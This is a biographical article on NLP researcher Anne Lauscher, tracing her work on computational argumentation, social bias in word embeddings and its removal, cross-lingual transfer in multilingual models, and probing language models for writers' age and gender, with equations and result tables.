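# Anne Lauscher: career and research from Mannheim to Hamburg

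## Doctoral work at Mannheim on analysing arguments, 2017–2020

Anne Lauscher is a German researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse and produce human language. She is Professor of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at the University of Hamburg, where her group studies conversational AI systems.

Lauscher began her research career at the University of Mannheim, studying how to represent text in a computer so that software can analyse arguments. This work forms the core of her doctoral thesis, *Language Representations for Computational Argumentation* (Lauscher, 2021).

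### Words as numbers

Software cannot calculate with words, so every NLP system first turns text into numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that stands for one word. A program learns these lists by guessing, over a very large body of text, which words occur near which. In one widely used method, skip-gram, each word w has a list x and each possible neighbour c has a list y, and the program computes

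P(c | w) = exp(y_c · x_w) / Σ_v exp(y_v · x_w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers until real neighbours get high probabilities. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so "professor" lands near "lecturer" and far from "gravel".

With only one list per word, though, "grounds" gets the same numbers in "grounds for a claim" and in "coffee grounds". A pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a new list for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and making the network predict them. This teaches the network general patterns of English, but it needs fine-tuning to do a particular task. To build a detector of claims, for example, a researcher adds a small output layer and continues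 training the network on sentences that people have labelled as claims or not. Lauscher's papers of 2017 and 2018 use the older fixed embeddings, and most of those from 2020 use BERT.

### From citations to arguments

Lauscher credits Federico Nanni, who initially supervised her master's thesis, with making her want to do a doctorate. The Linked Open Citation Database, a project to let libraries contribute to an open record of which publications cite which, funded her at first. She was first author of the project's 2018 paper, written with Kai Eckert of Stuttgart Media University and seven others.

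In the acknowledgements of her thesis, Lauscher names Goran Glavaš as her primary supervisor, Simone Paolo Ponzetto as her second and Eckert as her third. On an earlier Mannheim staff page, *Anne Lauscher*, she listed only Ponzetto and Glavaš as supervisors and described Eckert as a partner in the work on scientific publications.

Lauscher's work on citations led to work on arguments, because scientists cite to persuade. In 2017 she and the three supervisors trained classifiers to recognise whether a citation was favourable or critical, and what purpose it served. The classifiers beat earlier results on a standard dataset by a wide margin. But a linear classifier that used only weighted word counts did nearly as well as their neural network, and embeddings trained on specialist text gave no observable gain over general ones.

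Computational argumentation, the field she had entered, is the automatic analysis and generation of arguments. The basic unit is a claim and the premises its author gives for it. In the sentence "Our method is better than earlier ones, because it needs less data to do as well", the part after "because" is a premise that supports the claim before it. A critic who replied that the method fails on noisy data would be attacking the claim. Analysis software usually first identifies whether a passage contains an argument, then marks where each claim and premise begins and ends, and finally predicts the links between them.

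Lauscher adapted a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The birthplace is the data and the nationality is the claim. Toulmin called the rule that connects them the warrant. Here, the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Writers often leave the warrant unstated. Lauscher kept claims and data in her own scheme and dropped parts of the model that rarely appeared in scientific papers.

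### The Dr. Inventor corpus

In 2018 Lauscher, Glavaš and Ponzetto applied that scheme to the Dr. Inventor corpus, a collection of 40 computer-graphics papers with 10,789 sentences. Other researchers had already marked the role of each sentence (background, approach, outcome and so on), the text that explains each citation, the authors' judgements of advantage or limitation, and the relevance of each sentence to a summary, but nobody had marked the arguments. The new annotations mark claims about the authors' own work, claims about other people's work, and data, which are the facts that authors give as evidence. They also show where one component supports or contradicts another, and where the same claim is repeated.

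A paraphrased example from the corpus is "our method preserves the fine detail of the motion quite well, since Jacobian values steer the rate control." The first half is an own claim, the second half is data, and a support link joins them. A bare citation can also count as data when it backs a claim about earlier work, which partly explains why data components average only 26 characters, compared with 86 for own claims.

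Four annotators, one of them an expert in computer science, practised on five papers and discussed their differences after each. Lauscher measured their agreement by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and here reflects how much of one annotator's marking another reproduced. Agreement on components rose from 20 to 60 over the five rounds, or to 73 with partial overlaps counted as matches. Agreement on links reached only 34, or 47 with partial overlaps counted. It was lower partly because a link can match only if both its ends do, and partly, Lauscher argues, because a text often allows several valid readings of how its pieces connect. In the sentence about motion, for example, a second reader could take the remark on Jacobian values as another claim about the authors' own design, and the two annotations would differ without either being wrong.

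The annotators then divided the other 35 papers among themselves without overlap, so most labels in the corpus come from a single annotator. The finished layer has 12,289 components and 6,530 links, of which 5,790 mark support and only 696 mark contradiction. On average, 63 claims per paper have no links. Lauscher also ranked the claims by PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, and in 30 of the 40 papers the top claim was about other people's work. She takes this to mean that graphics researchers argue harder for the gap they want to fill than for their own solution, for which the results are often enough.

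The corpus made it possible to test whether arguments underlie the other features of scientific writing. With Eckert, the team trained one network on two tasks at once: finding argument components, plus one of the four older tasks. The two tasks shared the layers that read the sentence and had separate output layers. Training minimised a combined error,

L = Σ_t [ L_t / (2σ_t²) + ln σ_t² ],

where L_t is the error on task t and σ_t² is an estimate of how uncertain that task is. A noisy task gets a large σ and counts for less, while the logarithm keeps σ from growing without limit. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the labels of each task, for the simpler of two network designs on 12 papers that the team had kept out of training.

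| Task | Trained alone | With arguments, equal weights | With arguments, uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explaining a citation | 46.1 | 43.8 | 49.9 |
| Role of the sentence | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Subjective judgement | 20.5 | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| Relevance to a summary | 31.5 | 32.2 | 34.8 |

All four tasks improved with the uncertainty weights, but finding the arguments themselves got worse, falling from 44.7 on its own to between 38.6 and 41.0. Lauscher took this one-way benefit as support for the idea that a paper's arguments guide the rest of its rhetoric. The results do give it some support, but the gains are small, though statistically significant. Three of the four disappear under equal weights, and every paper comes from computer graphics.

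### What makes an argument good

Finding the parts of an argument is little help to a writer who wants to improve it. In 2020 Lauscher took up argument quality with Lily Ng, Courtney Napoles and Joel Tetreault, researchers at the writing-software company Grammarly. They used a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues had drawn from the theory of argument, with three main dimensions:

- **Cogency** is the logical side: whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.
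- **Effectiveness** is persuasive power. It covers the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness and the order of presentation.
- **Reasonableness** is the argument's worth to the wider debate, including whether it answers the obvious counterarguments.

An invented restaurant review might read, "Don't go. My soup was cold and the waiter laughed at me." The reasons are relevant, but one bad evening is weak evidence, so cogency is moderate. Reasonableness is low because the writer never considers that the evening may have been unusual. Effectiveness is harder to score. A rater moved by the laughing waiter might give it four out of five, while another who distrusts an angry stranger might give it two. The effectiveness score combines five separate considerations. In her thesis, Lauscher illustrated disagreement between raters with an argument they had scored for effectiveness.

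Wachsmuth's group had collected 15 scores for each of 304 arguments and found the task too complex to give to untrained online workers on a large scale. The new team ran 14 pilot studies with four experts, all with advanced degrees in linguistics, to simplify it. Raters now gave four scores, one for each of three dimensions and one for overall quality, on a five-point scale instead of a three-point one. The finer aspects became on-screen questions, such as whether the author was qualified to make the argument, which raters read but did not have to answer. Experts and crowd workers rated some of the same arguments so the team could compare the two groups in each domain.

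The resulting GAQCorpus has about 5,300 English arguments from debate, question-and-answer and review forums. Annotators also disagreed in a rival project that used a much simpler question than the fine-grained approach. When asked whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech, their average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lauscher and the Grammarly team then trained models, including BERT, to predict the scores, and evaluated them by how well their predictions correlated with human ratings. Predicting all four scores together worked better than predicting each alone. Combining data from the three kinds of website also improved predictions for each kind, although reviews and debate posts look very different as arguments. Quality ratings, like the features of scientific papers, seem to carry information about one another that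 a shared model can use.

Two other projects in 2020 tried to give BERT knowledge that is hard to learn from which words occur together. LIBERT added a third task to BERT's original training, classifying the relation between two words, so that the network would distinguish words with similar meanings from words that merely share a topic. The second project left the trained BERT unchanged and put facts from collections of common-sense knowledge into adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the network. Both methods improved results on some tests of language understanding and reasoning.

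During her studies, Lauscher did research internships at Grammarly in New York and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, and later worked for both as an independent research contractor.

### Careless peer review and the large models

Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt was a co-author of the adapter study. Lauscher's later work with Gurevych is also about argument in science, this time the arguments made by peer reviewers, and it shows how much the methods have changed since 2018.

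In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "lazy thinking", the habit of dismissing a paper by a rule of thumb, such as that its results are not surprising or that it could have included one more experiment. They used GPT-4 to pick out 1,776 suspect passages from reviews of NLP papers, and experts sorted 500 of them into 16 types of lazy thinking plus two remaining categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the experts was 0.31 under the field's existing guidelines and rose to 0.52 with fuller guidelines that included worked examples.

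Given a single example, several large open models distinguished lazy passages from sound ones more than 85% of the time. They were less accurate at naming the type of laziness. The best of them, Qwen, reached 31%, and 59% after further training on the new dataset. In a small experiment, doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews, some with the labels and some with the guidelines alone. Judges rated the versions from the group given labels as more constructive in 70% of comparisons.

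The successor, *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026), covers vagueness as well as laziness and allows a passage to have several faults. Its dataset, LazyReviewPlus, has 1,309 sentences. A language model first splits the review into argumentative segments. It uses the same begin, inside and outside tags that Lauscher had to train a network to assign in 2018, but without training for the task. The model then answers ten yes-or-no questions per fault, and the answers are encoded as a row of ones, minus ones and zeros. An ordinary classifier, of a type dating from 2006, uses that row to make the final decision.

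This hybrid scored 0.51 on a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. The best language model used alone, without training for the task, scored 0.23. RoBERTa, a 2019 model closely related to BERT, reached 0.39 after fine-tuning. At the hybrid's most cautious setting, 90% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 24% of the faults. All the language models tested were open ones with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the gap may well be narrower for the strongest commercial systems.

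For each fault, the system also writes advice to the reviewer. It fills in a template, produces several versions, and repeatedly scores and merges them. When doctoral students revised reviews with this advice, the number of detected faults fell by 92.4%. It fell by 85.2% when they saw only the names of the faults, so most of the drop came from naming the faults. But judges found the reviews revised with advice more constructive in 85% of direct comparisons.

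These experiments involved a few students. Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, had already tested automated advice on a much larger scale, in a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Authors and reviewers wrote longer replies to each other when reviewers had received the advice. That system ran on Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and did not check reviews against a conference's written guidelines. Purkayastha and colleagues built their system to check reviews against such guidelines, using open models that can keep confidential reviews private.

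## Doctoral work on transfer between languages and social bias, 2019–2021

From 2019 Lauscher worked on measuring and removing social bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs learn from text to represent words. Embeddings pick up the stereotypes in that text. If "man" appears near "programmer" more often than "woman" does, the numbers for "man" and "programmer" end up more alike than those for "woman" and "programmer". Lauscher considered the problem especially serious in systems for computational argumentation, because people may come to rely on them when they form opinions.

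### Measuring bias with word lists

The usual measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people's responses to words. WEAT replaces response times with the similarity between embeddings.

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each target word w, the test computes

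s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

which is positive if w lies closer to the male words. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

The numbers in this small example are invented.

| Target word | Mean similarity to male words | Mean similarity to female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
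| chemistry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| poetry | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| dance | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The science words average 0.15 and the arts words −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so d is about 1.9, close to the highest possible value of 2. To check whether chance could explain a result, the test splits the target words into two new sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap exceeds the original. The actual science and arts lists have eight words each, which allows 12,870 splits.

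Caliskan's team had tested only English, one embedding method (GloVe) and one body of web text. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) asked whether the measured bias stays the same when those choices change. They machine-translated the word lists into six languages, and native speakers corrected the results. Where a word had masculine and feminine forms, such as *Freund* and *Freundin* in German, they included both so that grammatical gender would not be mistaken for a stereotype.

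The measured bias depended heavily on the embedding method, even when the training text was the same. All three main methods, trained on English Wikipedia, placed male names nearer to career words and female names nearer to family words, with effects between 1.75 and 1.83. But in three tests of whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do, GloVe gave effects of 1.16 to 1.40, while CBOW and fastText gave slightly negative ones that were not significant. Lauscher and Glavaš suggested that fastText may be less exposed to bias because it also uses fragments of words, but that does not explain the results for CBOW, which uses whole words.

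GloVe embeddings trained on tweets showed less bias than those trained on Wikipedia, which surprised the two researchers. The career and family effect, for instance, was 1.2 for tweets and 1.8 for Wikipedia.

The next table compares languages, using fastText and each language's Wikipedia. An asterisk marks effects that were not significant.

| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
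|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Maths/arts, male/female | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
| Science/arts, male/female | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |

The link between names and careers is strong in every language, but the other two rows vary widely. The German Wikipedia is the second largest of the seven, so Lauscher and Glavaš took its low scores as a sign that German texts really are less biased. The Turkish column is a reason for caution, because the maths and science tests give opposite results even though the subjects are closely related. With such short word lists, the choice and translation of individual words probably affect the results a good deal. In 2020 Lauscher extended the tests to Arabic with Rafik Takieddin, Ponzetto and Glavaš.

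### Three ways to remove bias

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, including Ponzetto and Ivan Vulić of Cambridge, then turned to debiasing in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing of Distributional Word Vector Spaces* (2019), which they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2020. They first distinguished two ways to specify a bias. An explicit specification gives both the target sets, such as science words and arts words, and the attributes, such as gendered words. An implicit specification gives only the two target sets.

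After debiasing, explicit bias remains if science words are still closer to "he" than arts words are, while bias can remain implicitly if the two groups still form separate clusters, even when both are equally close to "he".

The lists are short, so the team added near-synonyms to them automatically. They trained on the added words and kept the original ones for testing. Some additions were poor. For example, the arts list gained "untried" and "hop", apparently as near-synonyms of "novel" and "dance".

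The first method, GBDD, removes a direction. It subtracts the embedding of every arts word from that of every science word, so eight words on each side would give 64 differences. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction b that these differences have most in common. Finally, the method removes from each embedding x in the vocabulary the part that lies along b:

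x′ = x − (x · b) b.

If x is (0.6, 0.8) and b is (1, 0), x′ is (0, 0.8). A word whose vector is at right angles to b doesn't change. An earlier version of this idea needed matched pairs such as "man" and "woman", but GBDD does not.

The second method, BAM, aligns the space with itself. It uses the same pairs of words to find the rotation W that brings the science words as close as possible to the arts words. A rotation changes no distances, so the rotated space XW is exactly as biased as the original space X. The debiasing comes from averaging the two:

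X′ = ½ (X + XW).

DebiasNet, the third method, is a neural network with five hidden layers, and it needs an explicit specification. Each training example consists of a science word t₁, an arts word t₂ and an attribute word a, such as "he". Training minimises

J = (dist(t₁′, a′) − dist(t₂′, a′))² + 0.2 × (dist(t₁, t₁′) + dist(t₂, t₂′) + dist(a, a′)),

where a prime marks the network's output and dist is 1 minus the cosine. The squared term pushes the science word and the arts word to the same distance from "he". The rest penalises the network for moving words far from where they started, which would destroy their meanings.

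The results below are for English fastText embeddings on the science and arts test. The third column shows how well a clustering program could still separate science words from arts words, where 50 is chance. The last column shows how well the embeddings match human ratings of word similarity, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Embeddings | WEAT effect | Separation of the two groups | Match with human ratings |
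|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.30 | 100 | 38.2 |
| After GBDD | 0.96 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| After BAM | 0.10* | 99.8 | 37.7 |
| After DebiasNet | 0.05* | 99.8 | 34.1 |

GBDD left most of the explicit bias but brought the clusters much closer to merging. BAM and DebiasNet did the reverse. Applying GBDD and BAM together reduced both the explicit bias and the separation between clusters, with an effect of 0.18 and a separation score of 65 in one order, and 0.57 and 60 in the other.

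This pattern did not hold everywhere. With GloVe embeddings, BAM lowered the effect only from 1.28 to 1.08. The team also tested a harmless association, that flowers lie closer to pleasant words than insects do. On this test with fastText, BAM barely changed the effect (1.67 to 1.57), while GBDD nearly removed it (0.08).

The team then reused the English debiasing in the other six languages without writing new word lists for training. They used translations of 5,000 common words to learn a map from each language into the English space, and applied the English method there. In the science and arts test, only Spanish and Turkish had a significant bias. GBDD cut the Spanish effect from 1.16 to 0.41 and BAM cut it to 0.11, and neither remaining effect was significant. The Turkish effect started at 1.72 and stayed above 1.4 after each method used alone, which the team attributed to a poor map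 between Turkish and English.

German had almost no measured bias at the start (0.05), but BAM gave it a significant bias in the opposite direction (−0.97). DebiasNet did the same to Italian, which went from 0.10 to −1.05. The flower and insect test is more informative about transfer because all six languages started with a strong effect. GBDD reduced it in all six, by 41% to 98%.

In 2021 Lauscher, Niklas Friedrich, Ponzetto and Glavaš turned the framework into DebIE, a platform for measuring and removing bias in embeddings.

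### Hidden bias and harm in applications

The framework's separation test comes from Gonen and Goldberg (2019). Their paper, *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two existing debiasing methods and argued that they mostly hide gender bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the old associations, and a program could recover those associations. The scores of 99.8 for BAM and DebiasNet support this argument.

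GBDD performs better on this test, but it is debatable whether a perfect result is desirable. Lauscher and colleagues pointed out that a user might want insects to be as pleasant as flowers in the embedding space without making the two indistinguishable; the same could be said of physics and poetry.

More fundamentally, WEAT may not predict harm in applications at all. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with measures of unequal treatment in several tasks and languages. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists that matched the bias in each application. WEAT scores then tracked bias in coreference resolution (working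 out whom a pronoun refers to) but had little or no relation to bias in hate-speech detection. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on the coreference task. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

Lauscher ran one application test of her own for the thesis. She trained a simple network on 550,152 pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. She then gave it nearly two million pairs such as "A gentleman owns a car" and "A physician owns a car". The right answer is always "neither", because a physician may or may not be a man. With the original fastText embeddings, the network gave that answer 55.1% of the time. The figure rose to 62.2% with GBDD and 57.1% with DebiasNet,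 but fell to 47.2% with BAM. Every combination of methods also did worse than the original embeddings.

GBDD also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary inference questions from 71.5% to 57.5%, although the ratings test in the table had shown no loss of meaning. A less accurate network may answer "neither" more often for reasons unrelated to gender, so GBDD's seven-point gain is weak evidence of fairness. Lauscher offered two explanations for the mixed results. Training on so many sentences changes the embeddings again and may overwrite the debiasing. The word lists also linked gender to science and the arts, while the test was about occupations. Both explanations are plausible and suggest that debiasing embeddings separately from the application is not enough.

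Lauscher's next projects dealt with whole language models. With Soumya Barikeri, Vulić and Glavaš, she built RedditBias (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments for measuring and reducing bias in conversational models. The team searched for comments that mentioned a minority group near a stereotypical word, and annotators marked the biased ones.

In *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022) applied the same approach to arguments from debate.org. Four annotators labelled 1,860 sentences about Muslims, judging 35% biased, and 862 about queer people, judging 42% biased. Their agreement was about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. They tended to disagree when a debater condemned gay relationships but not gay people, or criticised Muslims but not Islam.

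To test a language model, the team took each biased sentence and swapped the group, for example replacing "gay" with "straight". They compared the model's perplexity on the two versions. Perplexity is lower when the model rates a sentence as more probable. For one sentence calling gay people's behaviour immoral, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 218, against 363 for the version about straight people. The team used a statistical test over all the pairs to check whether the model favoured the stereotypes in general.

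Further training on online arguments, a common way to prepare models for argumentation tasks, strengthened the bias against Muslims in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a conversational model. DialoGPT was initially biased against stereotypes about queer people, but the training reversed this bias. RoBERTa showed no significant change.

The team debiased the models by adding adapters and training these on text that included both the original sentences and the swapped ones. This reduced the measured bias and preserved, or sometimes improved, performance at predicting argument quality, the task Lauscher had studied with Grammarly. On one of two datasets, the best results came from combining a debiasing adapter with one trained on arguments. In the thesis, by contrast, debiasing reduced accuracy. The performance results show how well the models rate arguments, not whether their ratings treat groups fairly.

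### How well models transfer between languages

The debiasing experiments had transferred a method from English to other languages. In *From Zero to Hero* (2020), Lauscher and her joint first author, Vinit Ravishankar of the University of Oslo, worked with Vulić and Glavaš to study such transfer for language models in general.

They tested the two standard multilingual models of the time. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, and XLM-R on a much larger collection of web text in 100 languages. Researchers commonly used both for zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which means training a model for a task on English examples and then using it in another language without any examples in that language.

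Three of the five tasks were about the form of sentences: labelling parts of speech, dependency parsing (finding which word in a sentence depends on which) and picking out names. Ravishankar ran these in 12 languages besides English. The other two, inference between sentences (14 languages) and answering questions about a passage (10 languages), needed more understanding.

Performance was lower in every other language than in English. On natural language inference, mBERT scored 82.8% in English and lost 7.8 points in French, 23.4 in Urdu and 33.0 in Swahili. XLM-R scored 84.3% in English and lost 6.1, 17.3 and 20.2 points in the same three languages. On question answering, mBERT lost 14.8 points in German and 43.2 in Thai, while XLM-R lost only 14.8 in Thai. The largest losses were in parsing, where mBERT dropped from 91.2 in English to about 31 in Japanese.

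Distance from English explains part of this, but with mBERT, Russian did no better than Chinese on inference even though it is more closely related to English. The team therefore compared the losses with several measures of similarity between languages and with the amount of text each model had been trained on in each language. With mBERT, the best predictor was grammatical similarity for parsing (a correlation of 0.92) and the amount of text for question answering (0.89). For inference with XLM-R, a formula that gave the two factors nearly equal weight predicted the score in a new language to within about two points on average.

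Each correlation is based on 10 to 14 languages, and languages close to English also tend to have more text, so the effects of similarity and amount of text are hard to separate. Similarity of sound systems was the best predictor of XLM-R's performance on question answering, a task that involves only writing, which seems a reason for caution about these correlations.

The team proposed few-shot transfer as a remedy. After training a model on English, they trained it further on a few examples in the target language. The table shows the average gains in points and the estimated cost of producing the examples.

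| Task | Examples added | Estimated cost | Gain, mBERT | Gain, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 1,000 sentences | $280 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| Parts of speech | 1,000 sentences | $73 | 25.4 | 27.3 |
| Names | 1,000 sentences | $60 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Inference | 1,000 sentence pairs | $10 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Questions | 10 articles | $30 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Adding just ten sentences improved mBERT's parsing by 13.7 points. The languages that had lost the most in transfer usually gained the most, and Korean parsing eventually rose by almost 40 points. For inference, small additions helped only XLM-R. With 100 examples, it gained 1.7 points, while mBERT scored one point lower than with none.

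The team also tried leaving out the English training. With 1,000 examples, mBERT then reached only 40.2% on inference, compared with 68.2% when it was trained on English first. Leaving out English made almost no difference for names (89.8 against 89.3). The case for few-shot transfer is therefore strong for grammar and names and modest for understanding. The costs are rough estimates from earlier annotation projects, and qualified annotators for a small language may charge more.

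Much larger models have since replaced mBERT and XLM-R, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lauscher returned to differences between languages in a 2025 study of hallucination in 30 languages.

### The thesis and its reception

The thesis organizes four years of work around five challenges in representing language for computational argumentation: adding knowledge that models do not get from ordinary text, handling specialist fields such as science, sharing knowledge between related tasks, covering many languages, and addressing ethical issues. It draws on ten publications, all with Lauscher as first or joint first author.

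The ethics chapter also lists limits of the bias research. The word lists treated gender as either male or female, and the tests did not account for how traits such as gender and class combine. Lauscher added that someone could use debiasing methods to increase bias.

Glavaš was the main examiner. The other examiners were Ponzetto, Eckert and Marie-Francine Moens of KU Leuven. Moens was the only one of the four who had not supervised the work. Lauscher defended the thesis on 2 August 2021 and, according to the University of Hamburg, received the highest grade, *summa cum laude*. In the same year Lauscher won the Maria Gräfin von Linden Award, which honours women researchers in Baden-Württemberg. In 2022 Lauscher was nominated for the dissertation award of the German Informatics Society and appeared on the list "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics for 2023".

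## Age, gender and identity in language models: the work begun in Milan, 2021–2024

After the doctorate, Lauscher became a postdoctoral researcher in MilaNLP, Dirk Hovy's NLP group at Bocconi University in Milan. Lauscher's papers list Bocconi as the affiliation from February 2022 at the latest. *Is (Multilingual) Pretrained Language Model Effectual for Sociodemographic Adaptation?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) still listed it that August. By November the affiliation was Hamburg, where Lauscher had taken up a chair in October.

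Lauscher wrote on the Bocconi staff page that the post aimed to bring demographic factors into language systems to make them more accurate and fairer. Part of the funding came from INTEGRATOR, a €1.5 million European Research Council grant that Hovy won in 2020, according to Hovy's *Curriculum Vitae*.

Hovy's earlier results had made the plan look promising. Most people have some idea of who is more likely to write "super cute" and who "rather satisfying", but NLP systems mostly treated all writers alike. In *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, Hovy (2015) used reviews from five countries on Trustpilot, a consumer website, to train separate word embeddings and classifiers for men and women, and for reviewers under 35 and over 45. On average across the countries, the separate classifiers did better than classifiers trained on mixed reviews at judging whether a review was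 positive and identifying the type of product. They also did better at predicting a reviewer's age when trained separately by gender, and gender when trained separately by age.

The gains were small, between 0.04 and 0.55 points of F1. Eight of the 30 individual comparisons showed a significant improvement, and in another (German product types, split by age) the mixed classifier was significantly better. But Hovy had kept the classifiers simple to isolate the effect, and thought that more sophisticated models could increase it.

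### Do language models encode who is writing?

Pretrained models such as BERT might already have learned differences between groups of writers without being explicitly trained to. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by probing the models.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal numbers. The researcher feeds reviews into the model, averages the numbers one layer produces for the words in each review, and trains the probe to predict from that average whether a man or a woman wrote the review. The language model itself does not change. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the numbers must contain something related to gender.

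A powerful enough probe might work out the answer largely by itself, however, so the team added a second measure, minimum description length. It counts the bits needed to send all the correct labels to someone who already has the model's numbers. With an untrained probe, each two-way label takes one bit, like the result of a coin toss. If a trained probe gives the correct label a probability of 80%, that label takes only −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits. The team trained probes on growing portions of the data and added up the bits needed for the labels in each following portion. A low total means the information is easy to extract. The two measures gave consistent results.

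The team used Trustpilot reviews to probe for age and gender, and posts from Reddit, Facebook and the fitness site Fitocracy to probe for gender only. As a control, the team also probed for grammar by asking whether a sentence was acceptable English.

With RoBERTa large, the probe reached an F1 of 80.7 when predicting the gender of public figures on Facebook but only 57.3 for members of the US Congress, who write more formally. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because women wrote two-thirds of the Facebook set and a quarter of the Congress set. DeBERTa, a newer model, beat RoBERTa by almost seven points on grammar but was no better on age and gender.

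Models also needed a great deal of text to learn these traits. The team compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different numbers of words and estimated the cost of developing each one.

| Words of training text | Estimated cost | Average gain in F1 over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | – |
| 10 million | $500 | 2.6 |
| 100 million | $5,075 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | $20,320 | 0.3 |
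| 30 billion | $609,600 | 8.6 |

The last jump may be due to the type of training text as well as the quantity. The smaller models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's 30 billion words also included news and web pages, which are probably closer to reviews and social media posts.

Information about age and gender was more spread out across the models' layers than information about grammar. Further training on tasks such as sentiment analysis did not add information about age and gender, and sometimes erased part of it from the last five to ten layers.

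A probe can succeed even if the model has not learned how men and women write. In Hovy's Trustpilot data, the most common topic was pets among women and computers among men, so a probe could do quite well by recognising the topic. A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information in other tasks.

### Does adapting a model to age and gender help?

Chia-Chien Hung, a doctoral student at Mannheim, worked on that second point with Lauscher, Hovy, Ponzetto and Glavaš. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022), they tried to teach models the link between language and the writer's age or gender, then checked whether the models became better at other tasks. The final version appeared in the *Findings* of the EACL conference in May 2023.

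They used the same Trustpilot data as Hovy. They trained a model on reviews with some words hidden, both to fill in those words and to predict the writer's gender (or, in a separate run, age group). The team balanced the two errors by their uncertainty, the method Lauscher had used in 2018 to train a network on arguments and citations together.

The important comparisons were with a model that received no extra training and with one trained to fill in hidden words in the same reviews, without information about the writers. The team ran all the experiments first with the multilingual model mBERT and then with single-language BERT models. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five countries.

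| Trait and task | mBERT, no extra training | mBERT, reviews only | mBERT, reviews and trait | Single-language, no extra training | Single-language, reviews only | Single-language, reviews and trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, sentiment | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Gender, topic | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Age, sentiment | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
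| Age, topic | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

Training mBERT on reviews and traits improved all four scores, by up to 1.6 points. Training on the reviews alone accounts for most of the improvement, including 1.0 of the 1.6 points for sentiment and gender. The higher scores therefore do not by themselves confirm Hovy's result.

Some of the remaining improvement came from giving mBERT more text in languages such as Danish or German. The model divides its capacity among many languages, so extra text in one helps it handle that language better in general. Single-language models have less to gain from extra text, and with them the improvement for sentiment and gender shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. Adding gender improved results by a few tenths of a point over using the reviews alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, and adding age made results worse.

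The team also replaced the reviews with social media posts or blogs whose writers' gender or age was known. Scores dropped by 0.4 to 1.0 points on average, and with gender they dropped further than for models that had only filled in hidden words. If the models had learned how men and women write, much of that knowledge should have carried over to reviews. In one test, models trained to predict age group did worse at it than models that had only read the reviews (60.0 against 62.5).

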